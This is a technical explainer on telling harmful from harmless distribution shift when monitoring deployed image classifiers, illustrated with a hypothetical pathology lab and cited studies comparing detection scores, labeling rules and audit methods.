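# Separating harmful from harmless distribution shift in deployed anomaly detection

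## Distribution shift, errors and the detectors that watch for them

Distribution shift is any difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in use. It is almost unavoidable. Hospitals replace their scanners, the light reaching a camera changes with the seasons, and new diseases appear. The model's accuracy may fall as a result, often without outward signs. Engineers therefore run a second program alongside the model, called an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when incoming data look unusual.

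Many of those alarms are useless. A model can stay accurate on data that look quite unlike its training data and fail on data that look ordinary. A shift is harmful when it raises the model's error, or some other chosen loss, by more than a stated tolerance. Otherwise it is harmless, or "benign" in many papers. A detector that reacts to every difference cannot tell the two apart. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) warn in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that needless alarms cause delays and make a model much more expensive to run.

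### A classifier of tissue slides

A hypothetical hospital laboratory uses a classifier to label digitised slides of lung tissue as no tumour, adenocarcinoma, or squamous cell carcinoma. In development, the classifier got 5% of slides wrong. The laboratory then buys a new scanner, which changes the colours and sharpness of the images, but the error rate stays at 5%. Later it switches to a new stain, and the error rate rises to 20%. The laboratory also receives a slide of small-cell carcinoma, a tumour type that is not among the three labels. Another slide, prepared and scanned like the training slides, shows tissue that could be either adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, and the classifier picks the wrong one.

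The laboratory wants the detector to ignore the scanner but raise an alarm for the stain, the small-cell slide and the ambiguous slide, even though the ambiguous slide involves no distribution shift.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a classifier that labels small patches of tissue as tumour or normal. They used patches from three hospitals as the reference and ran the unchanged model on patches from two other hospitals with different scanners and stains. Four standard measures of shift all separated both new hospitals from the reference. The classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random tumour patch a higher tumour probability than a random normal patch (0.5 is guessing), fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. Yet by Mahalanobis distance, one of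 the four measures, the hospital where AUROC rose was about twice as far from the reference as the hospital where it fell.

Knowing the cause of a shift is also not enough to tell whether it is harmful. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared AI grades for the same physical slides on three scanners, and most slides got identical grades on all three. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports a large drop in accuracy for a model that predicts how a laboratory preserved its tissue. The model was 89% accurate on slides from the maker's scanner it was developed with, but 56% and 50% accurate on slides from two other makers' scanners. Each scanner was paired with a different hospital, so the scanners may not explain the whole drop, but it is too large to ignore.

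### Four names for a shift, none of which settles harm

Researchers sort shifts by which part of the data changes. Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution in deployment.

- Covariate shift: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). The inputs change in look or frequency and the correct answer for each input stays the same. The new scanner and the new stain are both covariate shifts.
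- Label shift: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). The classes become more or less common, as when a screening campaign sends the laboratory many more healthy patients.
- Concept shift: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x), while Q(x) = P(x). The correct answer for the same input changes, as when pathologists revise the criteria for a diagnosis.
- Semantic shift: Q(y ∉ Y) > 0, where Y is the set of classes in the training data. Inputs arrive from classes the model was never taught, such as the small-cell carcinoma.

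The notation for covariate, label and concept shift follows *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). Terminology varies in other papers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats label shift and concept shift as types of semantic shift.

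Like covariate shift in the scanner and stain examples, label shift can be harmless or harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example with two classes of points, centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, each with a spread of 1. The share of the right-hand class falls from 70% to 30%. A classifier that cuts halfway between the classes gets about 2.3% of points wrong in each, so its overall error is about 2.3% both before and after the shift.

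Concept shift may do little or no harm. For example, revised diagnostic criteria may affect only a few slides, or may bring the official diagnosis into line with what the classifier already predicted. Because the inputs do not change, a detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect concept shift.

Semantic shift is the nearest thing to an exception. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a fixed list of diagnoses has to pick from that list even when the right one is missing. The laboratory's classifier is therefore certain to misread the small-cell slide. But if only one slide in a thousand is small-cell, the overall error for the month rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That is within any sensible tolerance, so the shift is harmless by this measure even though the patient's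 diagnosis is wrong.

### Harm to one slide and harm to a month of slides

Harm therefore needs two definitions. For a single input it is simply a wrong answer, f(x) ≠ y, where f is the model. For a batch of inputs it is a rise in the average loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the average loss the risk, write R_S(f) for the risk on the source (training) distribution and R_T(f) for the risk on the target distribution met in use, and count a shift as harmful when

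R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε,

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. With a source error of 5% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the laboratory should hear about the stain (20%) and not about the scanner (5%). The tolerance can also be relative, for example a rise of half over the source risk, or give way to a fixed limit such as "accuracy below 80%". *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise treats harm as an excessive rise over the source risk.

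Whether a shift counts as harmful can depend on the choice of loss. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to recognise dividing cells on slides from two scanners and tested them on a third. On one unseen scanner, a network labelled 21% of candidate cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. Much of the problem was the cut-off for labelling a cell as dividing. Moving it raised the average F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed and falsely reported cells) from 0.725 to 0.762 without changing how the cells were ranked. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a hospital that monitored AUROC would not have detected the problem with the cut-off.

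### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors use a formula to turn each input into a single number, the score, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold on familiar data held back from training, so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

The true alarm rate is the share of cases needing an alarm that get one, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases not needing an alarm that get one anyway. A threshold that passes 95% of familiar slides has a false alarm rate of 5% on them, or ten false alarms a day in a laboratory that reads 200. But the 5% holds only for slides like the old ones. After a harmless change of scanner, the false alarm rate can be anything up to 100%, because every slide may fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

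Lowering the threshold for an alarm produces more true alarms but also more false ones. AUROC summarizes that trade-off across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random case needing an alarm gets a more alarming score than a random case needing none, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores, but it doesn't reflect how rare the cases needing an alarm are, or give the error rate at the threshold in use. Papers often also report FPR95, which is easy to misread because they treat familiar inputs as the "positives". It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise no alarm when 95% of familiar inputs pass.

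This way of grading detectors goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). They tried to predict both whether a classifier would get an input wrong and whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. For both, they used the probability the classifier gives its top class, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, MSP separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

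The probabilities were a poor guide on their own, since a network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP worked as a score only because familiar digits tended to get even higher values. A large literature on out-of-distribution detection followed. Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017 and say the literature focuses on inputs from new classes.

### Six common scores

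A neural classifier turns an image into a feature vector z, the list of numbers in its last hidden layer. A final layer converts z into one raw score per class, the logit lₖ for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ). The common scores use values from different stages of this computation.

| Score | Formula | In plain words |
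|---|---|---|
| MSP | maxₖ pₖ | The probability of the top answer; low values raise the alarm. |
| Maximum logit | maxₖ lₖ | The raw score of the top answer, before softmax; low values raise the alarm. |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(lₖ) | The combined size of all the logits, with the sign reversed; high values raise the alarm. |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ) | The squared distance from the features to the nearest class average μₖ, adjusted for the spread C of the training features within their classes; high values raise the alarm. |
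| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖u − u₍ₘ₎‖ | The distance from the features, rescaled to length one, to the m-th closest training example; high values raise the alarm. |
| ViM | α‖r‖ − log Σₖ exp(lₖ) | The energy plus a rescaled length of r, the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data; high values raise the alarm. |

MSP, the maximum logit and energy are computed only from the model's outputs. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances measure how far an input's internal activations are from those of the training data. ViM combines an output score with an internal one.

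The output scores can disagree considerably. Suppose one slide gets the logits 12, 4 and 3, and another gets 5, −3 and −4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same for both slides, so both get an MSP above 0.999. But their energies are about −12 and −5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show the same thing with real images in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. A familiar photograph and a house number from an unrelated collection had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

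A slide with logits 10, 10 and 1 has an MSP of only about 0.5, because two classes share the probability, but its energy of about −10.7 is typical of familiar images. With hundreds of similar classes, MSP keeps flagging images that are familiar but hard to name, so Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the maximum logit instead in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The laboratory may still want these flags, since the ambiguous slide is one such image and the classifier gets it wrong.

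Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued for looking inside the network because an input can be far from all the training data and still fall well to one side of the boundary between two classes, where the output is confident. Their Mahalanobis score models the features of each class as a normal distribution and measures an input's distance to the nearest class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features they examined were not normally distributed, and measured the distance to actual training examples instead. *ViM*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), addresses the information lost in the final layer, where features can change without changing any logit. The residual r recovers some of that information, and the constant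 α puts it on the same scale as the largest logit.

No single score is best in every setting. Kahya and colleagues ran all six on a classifier of the two lung cancers in the laboratory's list, and gave it slides of pancreatic cancer. When the classifier used one feature vector per slide, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 91%, ViM 87%, and the other four between 80% and 81%. When it used many small patches pooled together, ViM was highest at 72%, Mahalanobis dropped to 62%, and the nearest-neighbour distance, at 49%, was no better than chance. Their own detector, which compares a slide with a text description and one example slide of each known class, scored above 96% in both settings. Rare lung cancers, including small-cell carcinoma, were harder to detect, with their detector reaching 87% and Mahalanobis just under 80%.

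None of the six formulas includes the correct answer y. A high score can mean that an input is unusual or that the model assigns similar probabilities to two answers, and we can only infer from this whether the model is wrong. That inference can be badly wrong. Of Guan and Zhou's two hospitals, the one where the classifier kept working had the larger Mahalanobis distance.

### Judging one slide or a batch

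A laboratory can use the score for one slide to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer or send the slide to a pathologist. Letting a classifier decline to answer in this way is called selective classification, and it requires balancing coverage, the share of slides answered, against selective risk, the error rate among those slides. A batch monitor evaluates a group or stream of slides, and its alarm concerns the model or the equipment. The natural response is to check the scanner, retrain the classifier, or temporarily stop using it.

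A detector that checks single inputs can disagree with a monitor that checks batches. Suppose a fading stain on microscope slides raises a model's error rate from 5% to 8%. Hardly any single slide would look alarming. In twenty slides, the expected number of errors rises from 1 to 1.6, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. In a thousand slides, it rises from 50 to 80, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 7, so the increase is clear if the correct diagnoses are available. Those diagnoses often arrive weeks later or never, and without them a batch monitor has to rely on statistical tests that compare new inputs or outputs with old ones.

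## Deciding whether the alarm means novelty or likely error

To evaluate a detector, the laboratory needs test slides, each marked as needing an alarm or not. Researchers disagree about how to mark them. Some want an alarm for every slide that differs from the training data, some only for slides showing a diagnosis absent from that data, and some for any slide the classifier gets wrong. The same detector can therefore score very well under one rule and poorly under another.

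Suppose the test set holds 1,000 slides, chosen to be harder than a normal month's work. The classifier correctly reads 630 of 700 familiar slides and 120 of 200 slides that are covariate-shifted because they come from new scanners and stains. The last 100 slides show tumour types outside its three labels, so it gets all of them wrong. Altogether it makes 250 errors.

| Rule | Slides that need an alarm | Total | Errors among them | Correct answers among them |
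|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every shift | 200 shifted, 100 new-class | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| New classes only | 100 new-class | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Familiar errors and new classes | 70 familiar, 100 new-class | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Every error | 70 familiar, 80 shifted, 100 new-class | 250 | 250 | 0 |

All four rules agree on 730 slides. They accept the 630 familiar slides that the classifier reads correctly and flag the 100 from new classes. They disagree on the other 270. Switching from "every shift" to "every error" removes the alarms on the 120 shifted slides that the classifier reads correctly and adds alarms on the 70 familiar slides that it misreads. Switching from "new classes only" to "every error" adds alarms on those 70 and on the 80 shifted slides that it misreads. The rule "familiar errors and new classes" comes from work that leaves covariate shift out of the test data, so the table treats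 shifted slides as accepted under that rule.

### A label that depends on the model

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), argue for "every error". For a classifier f and an input x with correct answer y, their label is

z = +1 if f(x) = y, and z = −1 if f(x) ≠ y.

A detector should accept inputs labelled +1 and reject those labelled −1. An input from a new class always gets −1, while a covariate-shifted input can get either label, depending on whether the classifier gets it right. Averly and Chao call this label "model-specific" because a different classifier would get different inputs wrong.

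They present the other rules as special cases of "every error". If the classifier read all 700 familiar slides correctly and none of the 200 shifted ones, its errors would be exactly the 300 slides that need an alarm under "every shift". If it read all 900 correctly, its only errors would be the 100 new-class slides. And if the test set had no shifted slides, "every error" would be the same as "familiar errors and new classes". This reasoning holds if the alarm is meant to prevent errors, but a laboratory that wants to collect slides from its new scanner makes no assumption about how well the classifier reads them.

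Real classifiers are far from either extreme. Averly and Chao compared two classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was a ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, and the other was a version of CLIP, which was trained on a much more varied set of images. They tested both on four collections of covariate-shifted images from ImageNet's classes, counting how many passed an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

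| Shifted images | ResNet-50 correct | Passed by MSP | CLIP correct | Passed by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newer photographs) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A (deliberately difficult photographs) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

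Rejecting all of ImageNet-R would discard correct answers on 36.2% of the images with the ResNet-50 and 60.6% with CLIP. Accepting all of it would mean accepting errors on the other 63.8% and 39.4%. With CLIP, MSP passed 92.3% of ImageNet-R, which counts as very poor detection under "every shift", but CLIP must have been right on at least 57% of the images that passed.

The ImageNet-A results are bad under any rule. MSP passed 81.5% of the images for the ResNet-50, which got every one of them wrong. ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because a classifier got them wrong with high confidence, so it is close to a worst case for a confidence score.

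The choice of rule also affects the threshold. A threshold that passes 95% of the laboratory's 700 familiar slides has to pass 665 of them. The classifier labeled only 630 correctly, so at least 35 of those that pass must be errors. If the laboratory instead requires 95% of the 630 correctly labeled slides to pass, it can reject all 70 errors. Misclassified inputs tend to have low scores, so the second threshold is stricter and also rejects more inputs from new classes. Averly and Chao found this improvement with all five scores they tried. MSP improved the most and matched newer methods.

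MSP was also the best of the five scores at separating right from wrong answers on familiar images with every classifier tested, and it was usually the best on shifted images. No score was consistently best on new classes.

Averly and Chao also report that the better a classifier does on shifted images, the easier it is to pick out the ones it gets right. Part of this trend comes from their measure, the F1 score for finding correct answers. A detector that accepts everything gets an F1 of 2a/(1 + a), where a is the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet-R, such a detector would score 0.53 with the ResNet-50 and 0.75 with CLIP.

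### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, arrived at the same rule from safety engineering. They call the inputs that a model gets right its scope, and flagging all other inputs "out-of-model-scope detection". They object to novelty partly because it has no clear starting point. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, and any of those steps could be the boundary. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts their rule partly to avoid this ambiguity.

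They then worked out how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. No such detector exists, but they could easily simulate one because they knew which images they had added to the familiar ones. They used two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new classes, others covariate shifts such as blur, and others adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

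With new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, because it accepted every familiar image that the network misclassified. With covariate shifts and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. These figures depend on the mix of images, because when a test set contains fewer new-class images, a larger share of the errors comes from other images. On the laboratory's 1,000 slides, a perfect new-class detector would catch only 40% of the errors.

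The ranking of real detectors also changed with the rule. Outside-the-Box, one of the six the researchers compared, draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything that falls outside. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out when they scored it on novelty. Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting detectors without the training images that the network misclassifies. There are few of these (127 of 50,000 for one network), but they tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Removing them raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its alarms that flagged real errors stayed at 68%.

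Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, want a detector to reject images on which a model's answer differs from the one a person would expect. In their experiments the expected answer is the dataset's label, so the detector should again reject "every error". They confirm how much the threshold matters. When they set it so that 95% of all familiar images passed, MSP let through 27.5 percentage points more new-class images than GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. When they set it using only the correctly classified familiar images, MSP let through 16.6 points fewer than GradNorm.

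One study of 45 classifiers concluded that no score consistently beats maximum softmax probability (MSP) by a significant margin, but the results varied by classifier. With a threshold that passes 99% of correctly classified training images, MSP made the wrong decision on 31.6% of test images for a ResNet-50, and the Mahalanobis distance on 68.1%. For NASNet-Large, MSP was wrong on 33.8% and the Mahalanobis distance on 25.0%. An engineer who picks a score from someone else's benchmark could easily pick one that works poorly on their own classifier.

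A 2025 preprint, *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, goes further and argues that looking for new classes makes too little use of these detectors. In its account, a detector measures how well the training data cover an input, and a network cannot be reliable on inputs the data don't cover, so detectors should look for subtle covariate shifts that reduce accuracy. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, using detectors this way cut the expected cost per patient by over 40%. That is a good reason to count covariate shifts that cause errors, but coverage is still not the same as correctness, as the laboratory's ambiguous slide shows.

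### What an error label leaves out

Novelty can be worth an alarm even when the classifier's answer doesn't matter. If the laboratory wants to teach its classifier a fourth diagnosis, it needs the 100 new-class slides, not the 70 familiar errors. Novelty also matters in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that the right intervention can differ even between shifts of the same type. A noisy slide may only need denoising, whereas a slide with an unfamiliar staining pattern may belong in the next training set.

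A classifier may also be correct by chance. Suppose it can reliably classify only 80 of the 200 shifted slides and picks at random among its three labels for the other 120. About 40 of those picks will be right, which together with the first 80 gives the 120 correct answers in the example. Under the error label, those 40 slides need no alarm, though a pathologist would surely want to see them.

A better target would be the probability that the answer is wrong, P(f(x) ≠ y | x), which is two thirds for every guess, whether or not it turns out to be right. Nobody can observe that probability for a single slide, so tests have to use right and wrong answers instead. A detector that flags all 120 guesses will therefore seem to raise 40 false alarms, one for each guess that happens to be right.

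Some researchers decide which inputs a detector should flag without considering the model's answer. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on skin-lesion photographs that had no ink marks or colour charts, then counted every photograph with such an artefact as one to detect. They did so because these artefacts make the classifier less accurate and are not recorded in the image's metadata. This is a cautious choice for medicine, but it means rejecting even photographs in which a small mark is nowhere near the lesion.

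Error labels also go out of date when the classifier changes. If a new version classifies 150 of the shifted slides correctly instead of 120, the number of slides that need an alarm falls from 250 to 220. Relabelling the test set takes little work if the laboratory has kept the correct diagnoses, because it only has to run the new version on the same slides. Rechecking the detector and its threshold takes more work. Novelty labels stay valid until the training data change.

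Some anomaly detectors don't monitor a classifier. A factory may have only pictures of good parts and want an alarm for anything else. Without a classifier f, the factory can't define harm as a classification error, f(x) ≠ y, and has to define it another way, for instance by the cost of shipping a cracked part.

A laboratory can still use a novelty score to find errors and judge each alarm by whether the network actually made one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried both kinds of signal on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An input monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation and two other simple properties with those of the training images. A model monitor looked for unusual values inside the network. The percentages below are shares of all test images.

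| Test images | Network wrong | Errors caught by input monitor | Correct answers it rejected | Errors caught by model monitor | Correct answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |

On ordinary images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the input monitor raised more than twice as many false alarms. In fog, the input monitor caught nearly every error by rejecting about 95% of all images. That may be the right response for an aircraft whose pilot can take over, but a laboratory with a new scanner would have to send almost every slide to a pathologist.

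### Can a classifier recognise what it was never taught?

Even a laboratory that wants novelty alarms may not get them from its classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that most detectors cannot tell whether an input comes from a different distribution. Such an input can have ordinary features, and the model can still be confident about which label to give it.

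In one experiment, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three classes it had learned with an AUROC of only 54%, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so it gave dogs and cats almost the same features.

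To see whether better scores could solve this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on correctly labeled features from both familiar and new-class images, an advantage no real detector has. On a difficult set of new classes, even this "oracle" fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC with the largest network they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images hurt with others, so an engineer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

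Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of novelty because networks can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about new ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so networks are unsure about them. Uncertainty scores separated new-class images from these familiar photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's classes, as they were about familiar images.

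A common remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues object that the networks increasingly agree as they see more familiar training data, even though the number of new classes in the world stays the same. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) show in *Position* that, however strange the input, disagreement among M networks can contribute at most log M to the entropy of their combined prediction, or about 1.6 for five networks. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and found that photographs of house numbers did not cause systematically more disagreement than familiar images.

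Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a separate model of p(x), the probability density of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues in effect argue that such a model is not enough either. By Bayes' rule, how likely x is to come from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | elsewhere) / p(x), and a model of familiar data gives only the denominator.

They illustrate this with familiar points spread normally around 0 and unfamiliar points around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar points falls off on both sides of 0, so a detector that uses it flags points far to the left as well as far to the right. Its AUROC is about 86%. If the model's centre moves far to the left, it describes the familiar points very badly, but its AUROC rises to 92% because only points on the right now look unusual.

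Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a sample of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of new classes on most of the benchmarks Li and colleagues tried, but it also cut accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. That makes it a poor choice for a laboratory that wants its classifier to keep working on a new scanner.

Their argument explains well why these detectors fail, but it doesn't show that they are useless. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), eleven scores on an ImageNet classifier all reached AUROCs of at least 94% on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals outside ImageNet's classes. On new classes chosen for their similarity to the known ones, their AUROCs were between 72% and 81%. The mismatch Li and colleagues describe is most serious when the new class resembles a known one, as a rare lung cancer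 does.

Some bad results also come from mistakes in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that had put a class from the training data among the "unfamiliar" images, and correcting this raised an AUROC from 33% to 91%. The oracle was a linear classifier on one layer's features, so a more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might have found differences that it missed. Li and colleagues' claim that the remaining error is irreducible is therefore too strong.

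Their criticism is much weaker when the purpose is to catch errors, because a model's uncertainty about its label is a sensible guide to whether the label is wrong, even if it is a poor guide to where the slide came from. This fits Averly and Chao's finding that MSP did best on errors while no single score did best on new classes. Confident mistakes remain a problem under both rules. For example, neither kind of score will flag a small-cell slide that produces the features of a typical adenocarcinoma.

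The classifier's own confidence is a reasonable starting point for deciding which slides to refer to a pathologist. To find new diagnoses, the laboratory should look for information from outside the classifier, such as the text descriptions that Kahya and colleagues used. To notice a new scanner, it should examine the images or their metadata directly rather than the classifier's predictions, because, as Li and colleagues point out, engineers design classifiers so that their predictions don't change under covariate shift.

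### Choosing a definition from the action

The laboratory can choose a rule by starting from what happens after an alarm.

1. Write down the action and who takes it. A pathologist may reread the slide, a researcher may save it for training, or a technician may inspect the scanner.
2. Decide whether the action would still be worthwhile if the classifier's answer were correct. If not, as with most rereading, use "every error". On the 1,000 slides, that means 250 alarms.
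3. If it would, decide which unfamiliar slides the action is for. Collecting examples of new diagnoses calls for "new classes only", with 100 alarms. Checking equipment calls for a rule about covariate shift, and "every shift" (300 alarms) is suitable only if new diagnoses should go to the same person.
4. If lucky guesses would be dangerous, add the kinds of slide on which the classifier has to guess to those that need an alarm, even when its answers turn out to be right.
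5. Mark the test slides by the chosen rule and set the threshold on slides that should pass. For "every error", these are the correctly read slides. Record the version of the classifier, and repeat this step when it changes.
6. If two actions call for different rules, keep two alarms and test each one separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise treats novelty detection and failure prediction as complementary. A small-cell slide may set off both, so that a pathologist corrects the diagnosis today and a researcher keeps the slide for the next version of the classifier.

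## Testing an existing detector for alarms on harmless change

Suppose the laboratory already has a detector, perhaps supplied with the classifier, and wants to know whether it will flag every slide from the new scanner. The laboratory can find out with a short audit if it has slides with known diagnoses, including some from the new scanner. It can't learn this from a published benchmark score.

### An audit with four sets of slides

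1. Run the classifier on the slides and sort them into four sets: familiar and correct, shifted but still correct, shifted and wrong, and new class. Decide which slides are shifted from records, such as which scanner produced them, and never from the detector's own score.
2. Set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of the familiar, correctly read slides. Keep that threshold for everything that follows.
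3. Measure the alarm rate on each of the other three sets, separately for each scanner and stain.
4. Compare the rates. Anything above 5% on the shifted but correct slides is the price of harmless change. The gap between the two shifted sets shows how well the detector separates harmful change from harmless change.

A laboratory that wants an alarm for every error should add the familiar slides that the classifier misreads as a fifth set.

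Here are made-up results for two detectors on the 1,000 slides from the previous section.

| Set | Slides | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct | 630 | 5% | 5% |
| Shifted, correct | 120 | 85% | 10% |
| Shifted, wrong | 80 | 90% | 55% |
| New class | 100 | 80% | 55% |

Detector A flags almost anything that looks different, including 102 shifted slides that the classifier labels correctly. Detector B flags only 12 of those slides but misses nearly half of the new-class slides and shifted errors. The better choice depends on how many slides the pathologists can reread.

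A single AUROC can hide this difference completely. AUROC is an average over pairs of slides, so when the "normal" slides come from two sources, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each source. Of the 750 correctly read slides, 84% are familiar and 16% are shifted. If detector A ranks new-class slides above familiar ones 90% of the time, but above shifted, correctly read ones only 40% of the time, its overall AUROC is 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 40% = 82%. A detector B that scores 82% against both has the same overall AUROC. That figure also depends on the mix, so if half of the correctly read slides came from the new scanner, A would drop to 65% and B would stay at 82%.

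The easiest way to get shifted slides is to rescan archived slides on the new scanner. The tissue and the diagnosis stay the same, so any change in the alarm rate must come from the scanning. But a small set gives only a rough estimate of the rate. With 120 slides, a measured rate of 10% is uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction.

### New classes in a familiar style

Public photo collections allow a similar audit, but it is hard to find images that differ from the training data only in their class. Many popular test sets contain only one kind of picture, such as textures, so a detector can do well on them by reacting to style. Others mistakenly include known classes. One lists "pastry dough" as a new class, although ImageNet already has a class for dough.

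Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a cleaner set. They started from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from, so that the familiar and the new images had gone through the same collection process. Then they removed four kinds of class:

- ImageNet's own classes, along with every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream.
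- All living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree does not link the two.
- Classes that a network might reasonably treat as variants of a known one. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may really have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and to such a network a cat is just an unusual animal.
- Classes that people cannot tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins.

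The final selection took 20 hours of looking through images, followed by a six-hour review. It left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. The detectors were the six common scores, maximum cosine, which compares the direction of the features with each class's weights, and two methods that alter the features before scoring. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH removes most activations and rescales the rest. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent. OpenImage-O is an older set of new classes from a different source, and ImageNet-R is the collection of art, cartoons and other renditions of known classes.

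| Score | New classes: OpenImage-O against ImageNet | New classes: ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | New classes: ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R | Errors: ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD | Errors: ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 | 66.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 | 58.4 |
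| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 | 52.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 | 67.1 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 65.7 | 47.9 |

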